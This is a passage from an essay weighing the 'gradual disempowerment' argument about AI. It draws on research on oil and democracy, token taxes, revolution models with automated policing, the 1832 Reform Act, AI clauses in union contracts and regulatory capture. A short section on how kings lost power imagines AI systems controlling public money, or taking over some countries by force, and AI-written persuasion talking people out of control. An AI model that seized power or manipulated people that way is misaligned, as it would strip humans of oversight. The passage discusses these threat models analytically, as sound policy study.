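Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) overlook this split in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They use rentier states to argue for taxing AI, and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to believe of Oman, where the child death rate is far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. A better-founded worry is that Omanis have had little say in who governs them, however well the government has looked after their health. Most of the research on oil and politics that bears on the dependence argument is about how much say people have in who governs them.

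### Does oil hinder democracy?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those exporting more oil were more authoritarian, even after he accounted for other differences between them. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, call the article a landmark and count almost 4,000 citations to it.

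Comparisons between countries can mislead, because oil producers may differ from other states in their history, religion or colonial past, and those differences may explain both their politics and their reliance on oil. Their politics may even cause that reliance. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a blog post from a development institute at New York University, describes research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte. They argue that war and bad institutions make a country dependent on resources, because investors stay away from everything except the oil field and oil becomes most of what is left of the economy.

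Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to remove the problem by following countries over time. Venezuela's colonial past is the same in every year, so it can't explain why Venezuela was more democratic in one decade than in another. They assembled data on 163 countries, some of it going back to 1800. They measured democracy with the Polity score, an index of how open and constrained a government is, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In their main model, countries with more oil income became, if anything, slightly more democratic. They looked separately at 53 countries that relied on resources. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only 8 and to rise in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

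Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, ran the same data through the same models but split the period at 1980 for historical reasons. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies took most of the profits from oil fields in poorer countries. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate, expropriation raised the governments' share of the profits from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. The theory is about governments with money of their own, so most of the years in Haber and Menaldo's data could not be used to test it.

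The simplest version of the result uses the yearly chance that a country became a democracy. Countries count as oil producers if they earned at least $100 per person from oil.

| Period | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

If the later rates had held for all 22 years, an authoritarian country without oil would have had about a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic, and one with oil about 29 percent. The gap was wider for countries earning at least $500 per person, which became democratic at about a fifth of the rate of the others.

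### Why the methods disagree

In an invented example, an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 in 1975 to 30 in 2000, while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 30 to 55. The oil state gained 10 points and the others gained 25, so oil may have reduced its gain by 15 points. Someone who looked only at the oil state would see its score rise and conclude that oil did no harm. Comparing the countries only in 2000 would lead to the opposite mistake of blaming oil for the whole 25-point gap, when 10 points of it already existed in 1975.

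Andersen and Ross think the first mistake explains much of what Haber and Menaldo saw in their 53 countries. Democracy spread widely after the mid-1970s, and oil producers became more democratic too, but less so than other countries. The criticism doesn't apply to Haber and Menaldo's larger models, which included countries without oil, or to their test that compared each producer with its neighbors. Andersen and Ross say these analyses wrongly assumed that oil had affected politics in the same way for two centuries.

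The combined estimate assumes that without oil, the oil states would have gained as much as the others did. Smith and Waldner doubt this. They trace what looks like a worldwide effect of oil to particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa, where many of the large producers are. If they are right, the oil states would have lagged behind after 1980 even without oil.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if they divide the period at 1980, and by 4.7 points if they divide it at 1984. The estimate is almost five times larger with the later date, which is a reason for caution. Andersen and Ross do have reason to expect no sharp dividing year, since governments took over their oil at different times and often needed five or ten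 years to do it. But they concede they cannot prove that control of the profits made the difference, because they lacked reliable data on when each country nationalized its oil.

Some later work supports them. Analyses like this normally leave out countries with missing figures. Lall (2017) filled the gaps with several sets of plausible values and again found that oil went with less democracy, but only after the nationalizations. Lall's results agree with those of Kristopher Ramsay, who used natural disasters to isolate changes in the oil price that a producing country had not caused itself. The theory also implies that a government should become more accountable as its oil runs out, and Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) report this in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*. Ross wrote or co-wrote several of the studies on this side of the dispute, so they are less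 independent than their number suggests, but Lall's and Ramsay's studies are separate from his.

It seems more likely than not that since about 1980 oil money has helped authoritarian governments stay in power. This claim is narrower than the one writers on AI usually take from this research. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil on existing democracies.

### From oil money to taxes

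Even if oil does help autocrats, it may not be because they need taxpayers less. Oil lets a ruler cut taxes, but it also lets him spend more on his supporters, which he could do while taxing everyone as heavily as before. Only an effect that comes from lower taxes supports the claim that states serve people because they need their taxes.

One measure in the dispute, fiscal reliance, comes closer to that claim. It is the share of government revenue that comes from resources, and a government with a high share depends little on its taxpayers. Haber and Menaldo recorded it for 18 countries and found no sign that it made them less democratic. Andersen and Ross found that the relationship worsened after 1980. In their yearly model, the estimated effect goes from +0.047 before that date to −0.010 after it, so a favorable association disappears, but it is much less clear that a harmful one replaces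 it. For oil income, by contrast, the effect is clearly negative when they divide the period at 1982 or later.

Andersen and Ross put less weight on the reliance figures because they cover few countries and miss the money that rulers spend on supporters. That is fair when studying whether oil hurts democracy, but a test of whether needing taxes protects people should leave that spending out. The reliance figures are therefore the closest test of the dependence argument, and they give it the weakest support, although 18 countries are too few to count heavily against it.

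Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, expects further progress to come from new data, including data from inside countries. Jonathan Weigel provided such data in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). He studied a property tax campaign in a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where almost nobody had paid the tax before. Collectors went door to door in randomly chosen neighborhoods, and residents there became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Because the neighborhoods were chosen at random, differences in their history or culture can't explain the result.

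Weigel's experiment is good evidence that people demand more from a government that asks them for money. The dependence argument also requires that the government give in to those demands, and attendance at meetings doesn't show that it did. The experiment doesn't show that people who have voted and paid taxes all their lives would stop making demands if the tax bills stopped. They might keep making them out of habit, or because they had more to lose.

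### What Norway shows

Norway is the usual counterexample because it became one of the world's richest countries through oil and remained a democracy. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who explains that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905. It also had working courts, an honest bureaucracy and a press that watched both. The state put its oil income into a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

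Norway refutes the claim that a windfall always ruins a government, but a single case can't show which of the country's advantages mattered. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine contrast Norway's success with the misery of the Democratic Republic of Congo. A reader objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions made the difference. Norway was already well off before it found oil, for example, and its shipping and fishing industries had taught people skills they could use offshore. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, also counts Botswana as a success, which at least shows that success isn't limited to northern Europe.

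Norway is also a poor test of what happens when a state stops needing taxpayers. Drago and Laine list it among countries that earn most of their income from resources, but also say oil provides about 30 percent of its government's revenue. A government that raises most of its money in other ways still has good reason to keep its workforce healthy and employed. A supporter of the dependence argument could say that this is why Norway stayed accountable, and that its constitution had little to do with it.

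Comparisons of many countries are more informative. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This agrees with the studies that find no average effect on democracies. These democracies may also have been richer and more peaceful before they found oil, so the research can't establish that elections and courts protected them. It does suggest that a strong democracy is unlikely to weaken just because its government gains new revenue.

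Given this finding, disempowerment through lost tax revenue seems less likely in established democracies than the comparison with oil states implies. It seems more likely under authoritarian governments, because AI income could help them outlast pressures that would otherwise have brought them down.

### Where AI differs from oil

Drago and Laine expect AI to do more damage than oil. An oil state has some reason to develop other industries before its oil runs out, but AI doesn't run out. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still need, so the modest effects of oil don't rule out much larger ones from AI.

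AI also differs from oil in ways that make the comparison less alarming. Oil lies inside a country's borders, so governments could seize it in the 1970s. The value of an AI system lies largely in software that its owner can keep abroad. Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that imports its AI, such as Britain buying from American companies. Most of the lasting surplus leaves as license fees, which ordinary corporate taxes largely miss. In the version Wossnig considers conservative, the surplus is about an eighth of the country's output, and it could grow to a quarter or more as automation spreads.

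A country in that position would resemble an oil producer of the 1950s more than one of the 1980s. Foreign companies would take the profits, so the government would have no windfall to make it independent of its citizens. Up to 1980, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries did. Such a government could still run short of money and cut services, which would hurt people badly. But rentier-state theory is about governments with too much money of their own, so it fits the few countries that host the AI companies much better.

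Wages may also remain taxable for longer than the comparison suggests. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the economist David Autor and B. N. Kausik estimate that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied, while reducing workers' share of national income. A government could then keep collecting income tax from most people for years while AI companies grew much faster than wages. The estimate uses data from before 2022 and assumes competitive markets, so it is weak evidence about a world in which AI does nearly all the work. Still, a fall in workers' share of income is, by itself, a poor sign that governments have stopped needing taxpayers.

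### Who should receive the money, and when

If the harm depends on what institutions a country has when the money arrives, then courts, auditors and legislatures that can refuse a government money need to be in place before the government has AI income to spend without them. Drago and Laine acknowledge that few countries become excellent democracies in case they discover oil. They treat institutions mainly as a way to manage the income well, but the oil research also gives a reason to build them before the income arrives. Research on how democracies strengthen their institutions, and how long it takes, would then be more urgent than another estimate of how many jobs AI can do.

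Irwin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to taxes, urging governments to pass laws before they lose the incentive. They propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models of, for example, 10 percent of what a customer spends. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that developers count to measure how much a language model reads and writes. Like many sales taxes, the tax would apply only to final consumers, not to sales between businesses. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts, because an AI company could misreport its own. Irwin and colleagues want the revenue to go to the country where people use the model, so that poorer countries would also receive some.

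The idea has moved into American politics. Wossnig lists versions from the investor Mark Cuban, the Michigan Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo, whose 10 percent surcharge would go into a protected fund for displaced workers. Dave Friedman objects that AI companies decide how to cut text into tokens and could shrink the count. He adds that token prices have been falling about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge per token soon becomes either prohibitive or trivial. Irwin and colleagues' proposed tax is a percentage of the price, which avoids the second problem and reduces the first.

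Irwin and colleagues' argument from rentier states creates a harder problem for them. They fear that a government living on AI income will neglect its citizens, but a token tax would also provide that kind of income. Andersen and Ross found trouble in the years after governments captured the oil profits, and no sign of it in the years when foreign companies kept them. In a country with weak courts and no free elections, a successful token tax might give the ruler the independence that Irwin and colleagues warn about. The tax looks much safer in an established democracy, and the alternative may be a government that can't pay for schools or pensions.

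The design of the tax can reduce the risk. Consumers would probably pay part of a token tax through higher prices, and if their bills showed the tax, they might ask what they were getting for it, as Weigel's taxpayers did. Ownership may matter more. Autor and Kausik warn of political dangers if workers don't own a significant part of the capital that replaces them. If most citizens held shares in AI companies and paid tax on the dividends, the government would still collect its revenue from citizens, and they would have their own money to spend on opposing it.

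Shares protect people only as long as the government respects property, so this remedy also requires strong courts before the money arrives. The remedy is harder to arrange in a country that imports its AI, because foreigners own the valuable shares. Wossnig finds that a wealth tax on residents can't reach the income from those shares. Only a levy collected inside the country can, such as a tax on AI companies' local revenue or one withheld from license fees before they are sent abroad. Countries that own AI and countries that import it would therefore need nearly opposite policies. For an importer with weak institutions, the taxes that work best economically are also the most likely to give the ruler a windfall.

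## Whether political rights depended on the power to disrupt

People who pay no taxes can still strike, riot, refuse to fight or, in the extreme, overthrow the government. Some economists think ordinary people won the vote mainly through this power to disrupt. If so, AI could endanger political rights most by making governments safe from unrest, whatever its effect on jobs.

### Why an elite would share power

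Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, set out the theory that Garfinkel later borrowed. They start by asking why elites created most democracies, even though elites have a lot to lose from democracy because poorer voters will tax them.

*Our Argument*, the chapter that explains the theory in words, distinguishes two kinds of political power. De jure power, such as a party's right to govern after it wins an election, comes from institutions. De facto power is what a group can do to others by force. People without the vote have no de jure power, but they sometimes have a good deal of de facto power because there are so many of them.

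The simplest version of the model has a rich elite and a larger number of poorer citizens. The rich receive a share θ (theta) of all income, and a revolt would destroy a share μ (mu) of the economy's output. After a revolt, the citizens divide what is left and the rich get nothing. The citizens therefore have 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ afterward, so a revolt is worth their while if

$$\theta > \mu$$

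Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy produces 100, θ is 0.6 and μ is 0.4. The citizens have 40 and would have 60 after a revolt, so the elite has to concede something.

The rich could offer the citizens money. If the rich are a tenth of the population, a 60 percent tax on everyone, shared out equally, would cost the rich 30 and leave the citizens with 70. The citizens would prefer that to a revolt if they could rely on it. But they can usually threaten a revolt only for a short time, for example after a war or during a depression, and the rich can cancel the tax once the danger has passed. If the citizens see only an even chance that the rich will keep their promise, the offer is worth 55 to them, and they will revolt. The vote solves this problem because it lets the citizens set the tax themselves, even after they have lost the ability to revolt.

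In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) point out that, oddly, this reasoning implies that people who can threaten a revolt nearly all the time may never get the vote. The elite knows it will have to keep paying them, so its promises to do so are believable. They suggest that this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state. People who expect to soon lose the power to revolt have more reason to insist on rights instead of payments.

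### Automated policing and falling wages

Now suppose automation raises the rich's share of income to 0.9, and automated policing makes a revolt so destructive and hard to organize that μ rises to 0.95. The table shows the two changes separately.

| | Rich's share (θ) | Lost in a revolt (μ) | Citizens have now | Citizens would have after a revolt | Is revolt a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
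| Only wages fall | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 60 | Yes, a greater one |
| Only policing changes | 0.6 | 0.95 | 40 | 5 | No |
| Both change | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | No |

In this model, falling wages alone make citizens more willing to revolt, because they have less to lose. The threat of revolt disappears only when policing changes, so automated repression can matter more than the fall in labor's share of income.

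The example stretches the meaning of μ a little. Acemoglu and Robinson use it for the destruction a revolt causes and, loosely, for how hard it is to organize one, so μ would cover surveillance that caught organizers early. But they treat the cost of suppressing a revolt as a separate quantity. In the first example, democracy would cost the rich 30. If suppressing the revolt would cost them 40, they would grant the vote, but if machines could do it for 5, they would use the machines. Human forces are expensive partly because they are unreliable. When the Romanian government turned the army on demonstrators in December 1989, the army joined the demonstrators, and only the secret police stayed loyal.

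In this fuller version, falling wages do some harm. The larger the share of income that goes to the rich, the more they would lose to voters and the more they would spend to keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson expect elites to grant democracy mostly at middling levels of inequality, because few people want to revolt in a very equal society and the elite prefers repression in a very unequal one. So if AI shifted income to its owners, they would have a stronger motive for repression even if repression became no cheaper.

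Rich countries are mostly democracies already, so the danger there is that an elite takes the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson explain coups much as they explain democratization. An elite that could seize power now but might not be able to later will not settle for promises of lower taxes. They argue that high inequality makes coups more tempting. An automated army would presumably make coups easier to carry out.

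Thomas Apolte objects to the whole approach in *Why Is There No Revolution in North Korea?* (2010), arguing that Acemoglu and Robinson make an old mistake when they infer what a group will do from what would benefit it. Everyone gains from a successful revolt, including people who stayed at home, so each person has reason to let others take the risk. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss this problem, describing how the Viet Minh, the Vietnamese communist movement, gave land to peasants who cooperated, although the party believed in collective farms. But for most of the book they assume that citizens have solved the problem. If Apolte is right, inequality is a poor predictor of when people will revolt, and their ability to organize is a better one. That would make surveillance a greater concern, since it directly hinders organizing.

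### The riots before the Reform Act

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 is a good test of whether unrest wins political rights, because serious riots came shortly before it. From 1830, farm laborers in southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines, burned hayricks and demanded higher wages. They signed threatening letters with the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, found that pro-reform politicians won a larger share of seats in 1831 in English constituencies that had more Swing riots nearby. They counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 constituencies between the elections of 1830 and 1831. England had only about 344,000 voters, most of them fairly well off, so the study measures how people with power reacted to violence by people without it.

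The riots might have broken out in places that already favored reform. To address this, Aidt and Franck followed the same constituencies over time, so lasting differences between them could not explain the result. They also used a statistical method to isolate the part of the rioting that local politics did not cause. They conclude that the violence affected the 1831 election, which was essential to the reform that followed.

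Aidt and Franck's later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), finds a smaller role for violence. It examines how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill on March 22, 1831, shortly before that election. Violence in towns had some influence on their votes, but violence in the countryside had none. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform were important, and some members backed the bill because their own counties would gain seats. The two studies are compatible if rural riots frightened nearby voters more than they frightened politicians in London.

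The Act also fits the model imperfectly, because the laborers who rioted did not get the vote. It went mainly to middle-class men with property. In the simple model, such a reform achieves nothing because the poor still cannot set taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson say so in a footnote, and their later book adds a middle class to the model to deal with cases like this. The evidence from 1832 therefore gives more support to the general idea that elites act out of fear than to the claim that they grant the vote to make a promise believable.

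The courts sentenced some of the Swing rioters to death and had hundreds transported to Australia. The Luddites, textile workers who had attacked machines two decades earlier, had fared no better. Parliament made breaking the machines a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites. Neither group could defeat the state, but the Swing riots mattered politically because they frightened people who could vote. Workers displaced by AI might have the same indirect influence, as long as the people with power had something to fear from them.

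Evidence from other countries is broadly similar. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Foreign revolutions make a useful test because a country's own plans for reform can't have caused them. Still, news of a revolution can inspire reformers as well as frighten rulers, and it is hard to tell which effect mattered more.

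Adaner Usmani's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018) more directly studies workers' power to disrupt. It compares many countries over a long period, using employment in industries such as manufacturing, mining and transport as a rough measure of how much damage workers could do by stopping work. Countries where workers had more of this power tended to be more democratic, and countries with powerful landlords tended to be less so. If democracy depends on this power, a country could become less democratic even with nearly everyone employed, if workers moved from industries like rail to services like personal training, where strikes do less damage. But industrial countries also differ from others in wealth and education, and it is hard to separate the effects of these completely from the effect of workers' power.

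### Rights that nobody had to fight for

Elites' fear of revolution is only one explanation for the spread of the vote. In their 2000 article, Acemoglu and Robinson consider three others. Elites may have come to believe in wider rights, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform to strengthen its own position. They accept that all three probably contributed, but argue that the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They give this threat less weight in explaining votes for women, who in almost all European countries got the vote later than men, as their role in society changed and they entered the workforce.

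In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico explain how reform could happen without any threat. When few people can vote, a politician can win by giving favors to just over half of them. As the electorate grows, each favor has to be smaller, and offering something that benefits everyone, such as clean water, becomes a better way to win.

In an invented example, a government has 100 to spend, either on a water supply worth 1.5 to every voter or on cash handouts. With 100 voters, a politician can promise 51 of them almost 2 each, which they prefer to the water. The other 49 get nothing, so the average voter gets only 1. With 1,000 voters, a bare majority of 501 would receive only about 0.2 each in cash, so they prefer the water, and all of the original voters get 1.5. Most of the original 100 could therefore expect to gain from letting the other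 900 vote, even if those 900 were peaceful.

Lizzeri and Persico apply this to nineteenth-century Britain, where towns began to spend heavily on water and sewers. If they are right, an elite would lose something by abolishing elections, which would give people some protection even after they lost the power to disrupt. The amount of protection would depend on what the elite still needed from government. Rich people with automated factories would want clean water and honest courts, but might not care whether anyone else went to a good school.

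Slavery and serfdom also ended for several reasons. In Haiti, enslaved people freed themselves by force. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, soon after a large rebellion in Jamaica, but also after decades of campaigning by people who had nothing to gain from abolition. In central and eastern Europe, rulers freed their serfs partly because they thought serfdom made their armies weak. These rulers gave rights to people they wanted something from, as did the American frontier states that offered the vote early because they were short of settlers.

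Children are a harder case for the theory. They couldn't threaten anyone and were of little use as allies, yet laws against cruelty to them passed soon after organizations began to campaign. Those laws cost powerful people very little, whereas laws against child labor cost employers more. The comparison suggests that goodwill can be enough to secure protection when providing it is cheap. If AI made a society very rich, feeding and housing everyone might take only a small part of its income, and people might receive these without threatening anyone. The elite would have to give up far more to share political power, so goodwill is much less likely to provide it.

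### How kings lost their power

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument sometimes compare humanity's future with the fate of European kings. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from offices that collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century, when he had a real say in the rates and the spending. The king no longer has a say in either, despite the name. AI systems might one day similarly collect and spend money in the name of people who no longer control them.

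Critics of the comparison reply that British kings lost their power partly through violence. Charles I fought Parliament, lost and was beheaded in 1649. His son James II was driven out in 1688, the American colonies broke away by force in the following century, and the French beheaded Louis XVI in 1793. Later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew this history. If the critics are right, the comparison fits a scenario in which AI systems take over some countries by force and the rest surrender.

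Both accounts describe part of the history. Force decided the main question, whether king or Parliament would rule. The monarch lost much of the remaining power gradually. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, for example, and the power to do so faded through disuse. Nobody needed to threaten the king every year, because Parliament controlled the money.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the events of 1688 to explain how a temporary advantage can become a permanent one. Parliament removed James II with the help of a Dutch army, but it could not count on that help every time. Parliament therefore changed the rules while it was strong. It would meet regularly instead of waiting for the king to call it, and it took control of taxes and spending. Its members also held much of the government's debt, so they had a personal interest in defending the new arrangement.

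Some participants in the debate suggest that persuasion also helped people gain political rights. Most of the best writers were not aristocrats, and the French court read Voltaire because he was wittier than anyone who defended it. Some kings and nobles may have given up power because they had come to agree with people like him. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, they might talk people into giving up control. But the court had few witty defenders, while people who wanted to keep human control could use AI too, and might produce equally engaging material with a small fraction of the resources. This reply assumes that readers would look for such material.

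The kings lost power to people who had first gained the ability to hurt them, and this is what matters most about their case for the question of AI. If the same is true of humanity, a slow loss of influence should become dangerous at a fairly definite point, when the people or systems in charge could survive any resistance. Before that point, people could still take power back, though they might not notice that time was running out.

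### What workers can win before they are replaced

Screenwriters used their leverage early, when studios were only beginning to experiment with AI. The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers in the United States, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that ended the strike, text written by AI can't count as source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios can't make writers use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them was written by AI. The agreement doesn't forbid studios from using AI, and it leaves open whether they may train AI on writers' scripts, although the union kept the right to argue that they may not.

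Video game performers went further in 2025, after a strike of almost a year. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won a rule that companies must get a performer's consent to make a digital copy of their voice or movements and must disclose how they use the copy. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike. This protects the strike, because otherwise a company could use a copy of a striking actor's voice to keep producing their lines.

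In both cases, workers used their power while they still had a lot of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike would cost employers 100 a month today, 50 in three years and 10 in six. If a union accepts only a pay rise now, in six years it will have to defend that rise with a tenth of its current power.

An agreement on AI can have the same problem. The writers' agreement ran for only three years, until May 2026, so their protections after that depended on what they could win in the next negotiation. The performers' rule has a different weakness. It lets them veto copies of themselves, but a company doesn't need their consent to use a synthetic voice that isn't based on a particular person.

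The events of 1688 show that a gain can outlast the force that won it. Parliament gained control of the king's money rather than simply relying on his word, and its members had their own reasons to defend that control. Similarly, after Britain extended the vote again in 1867, the parties built national networks of clubs and organizers to win over the new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that investments like these help keep a democracy in place, because people will fight for them and are already organized to do so. Such investments do not guarantee that democracy will last, and Argentina went back and forth between democracy and dictatorship for most of the twentieth century.

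By that standard, a clause in a union contract is a weak protection, because only the workers defend it and their employer is learning to do without them. A law is somewhat stronger, because repealing it takes a majority. A seat on the company's board or a block of its shares may be stronger still, because it gives workers power that doesn't depend on their labor.

Peter Turchin, who studies what makes societies unstable, thinks displaced professionals will be harder to ignore than earlier victims of automation. His first example is horses in the United States, whose number fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them. This caused no political trouble because horses have no social power. His second example is men without college degrees, whose real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, though he attributes this more to their loss of bargaining power than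 to technology. He argues that discontented masses rarely make a revolution on their own because they need organizers, who usually come from educated people shut out of the elite.

AI threatens those same people. Turchin worries most about lawyers, a profession that produced Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The number of lawyers per thousand people in the United States rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 by 2010. About half of new law graduates who report a salary start at around $60,000, often with large debts, while a quarter start at around $190,000. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work.

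His argument helps answer Apolte's objection, because professionals have the skills and contacts to organize other people. It also separates the power to strike from the power to organize, which workers usually have together. An unemployed lawyer can't win anything by striking, but can still found a movement. Jedlička likewise expects skilled professionals to mobilize more effectively than the machine-breakers did. Professionals might therefore keep some of their power to disrupt after losing their jobs, at least until surveillance made organizing too dangerous.

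But Turchin is predicting upheaval, and he doesn't expect it to go well. He says societies in this position have usually ended up with a revolution, a civil war or both. He agreed with a reader that the country's age structure makes serious unrest less likely, since the most rebellious age group is shrinking, but replied that a surplus of young people is not the most important cause of instability. Even if a revolt succeeds, its leaders may keep power for themselves, as Lenin and Castro did.

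If Acemoglu and Robinson are even roughly right, workers who still have some leverage should ask for a legal limit on automated policing as well as protection at work. The limit would help keep protest possible for everyone, including people who have already lost their jobs. Unions have little tradition of bargaining over policing, and no single employer could grant such a limit. Unions would have to win it from a government while that government still depended on human police, who might refuse to break up a strike.

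## Whether publics and regulators push back in time

A legal limit on automated policing would protect people only if some agency enforced it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments mostly to fail at this kind of task, whereas Jedlička expects opposition strong enough to slow AI down or redirect it. Social scientists have long argued over both expectations, with some holding that societies defend themselves against markets and others that industries take over the agencies meant to control them.

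### How societies have defended themselves

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the classic account of how societies defend themselves against markets in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that a market economy has to treat labor, land and money as goods for sale, although nobody produces them for that purpose. Labor, for example, is what people do with their lives. If prices alone governed labor, workers could starve or wear themselves out whenever demand fell. So as markets spread in the nineteenth century, people of all classes demanded protection from them. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the reaction against it a double movement.

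Polanyi's main evidence is that countries with very different governments passed similar laws within a few decades of each other. Victorian Britain and Bismarck's Germany both regulated factories and provided for injured workers. He inferred that the damage itself had provoked the reaction, without anyone planning it. If he is right, AI should meet resistance from many groups that have little else in common.

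The history is less reassuring about timing. Parliament limited the working hours of apprentices in British cotton mills in 1802 and those of other children in 1819, but it left enforcement to local magistrates, and mill owners largely ignored both laws. It created the first professional inspectors in 1833, 31 years after the first law. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, there were four of them for about 3,000 textile mills.

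Protection from the market can also leave people with less power. Polanyi saw fascism as one way countries escaped the deadlock between markets and the people resisting them. A government could likewise halt the spread of AI while silencing its citizens.

Polanyi's theory gives a reason to expect a reaction while people still have leverage, which makes the early stages of a smooth decline less plausible. It doesn't refute the gradual disempowerment argument, because the people who won protection in his cases could usually vote, strike or riot, or had allies who could. If the double movement needs people with that kind of leverage, AI could weaken the reaction by reducing that leverage.

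### How an industry comes to control its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

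Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more than money. American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion a year, and he reckoned the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners who wanted a share.

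Consumers put up with this because resisting isn't worth it to them. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, $5 billion is about $25 each, and few people would organize a campaign over $25. Stigler thought an informed public would reject the import limits in a direct vote. But voting on every such question would be far too expensive, so people elect representatives and leave them a good deal of discretion.

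One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that every American state set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits wherever trucks competed with them. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances that trucks couldn't yet manage, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheeled trucks. The first two factors look like the influence of interest groups, but the third doesn't, because an official who cared only about the public's roads would also allow heavier trucks on better ones.

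Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that the largest developers will ask governments to require licenses that small rivals can't afford. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as a reason not to have a central AI regulator, but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It gives equal weight to the risk that the regulator might be influenced by other groups whose income AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies.

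If lawyers captured an AI regulator and reserved legal work for humans, clients would pay more, but people would keep a role in the legal system that they might otherwise lose. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest reserving some decisions for humans. Capture therefore doesn't always speed up the replacement of people, and anyone who uses it to predict disempowerment has to say which industry will capture the regulator.

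### Telling capture from suspicion

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that most claims of capture rest on weak evidence. One of its examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had set up a federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while hardly supervising them at all, and that it would adopt the railroads' view as it got older. The letter proves only that one well-placed lawyer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. Finding out whether he was right would require studying what the commission did.

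Carpenter and Moss raise the same objection to researchers who infer capture from a rule's effects. Large companies that stop opposing a safety rule once they comply with it may value it as a barrier to new competitors. The rule may also survive because the public likes it or because American laws are hard to change.

Later in the book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, an industry's influence makes a regulation do the public more harm than good. Under weak capture, the regulation still does some good, but less than it could. They suspect that nearly all regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. People who assume strong capture often conclude that the agency should be abolished, but a weakly captured agency is worth keeping and improving.

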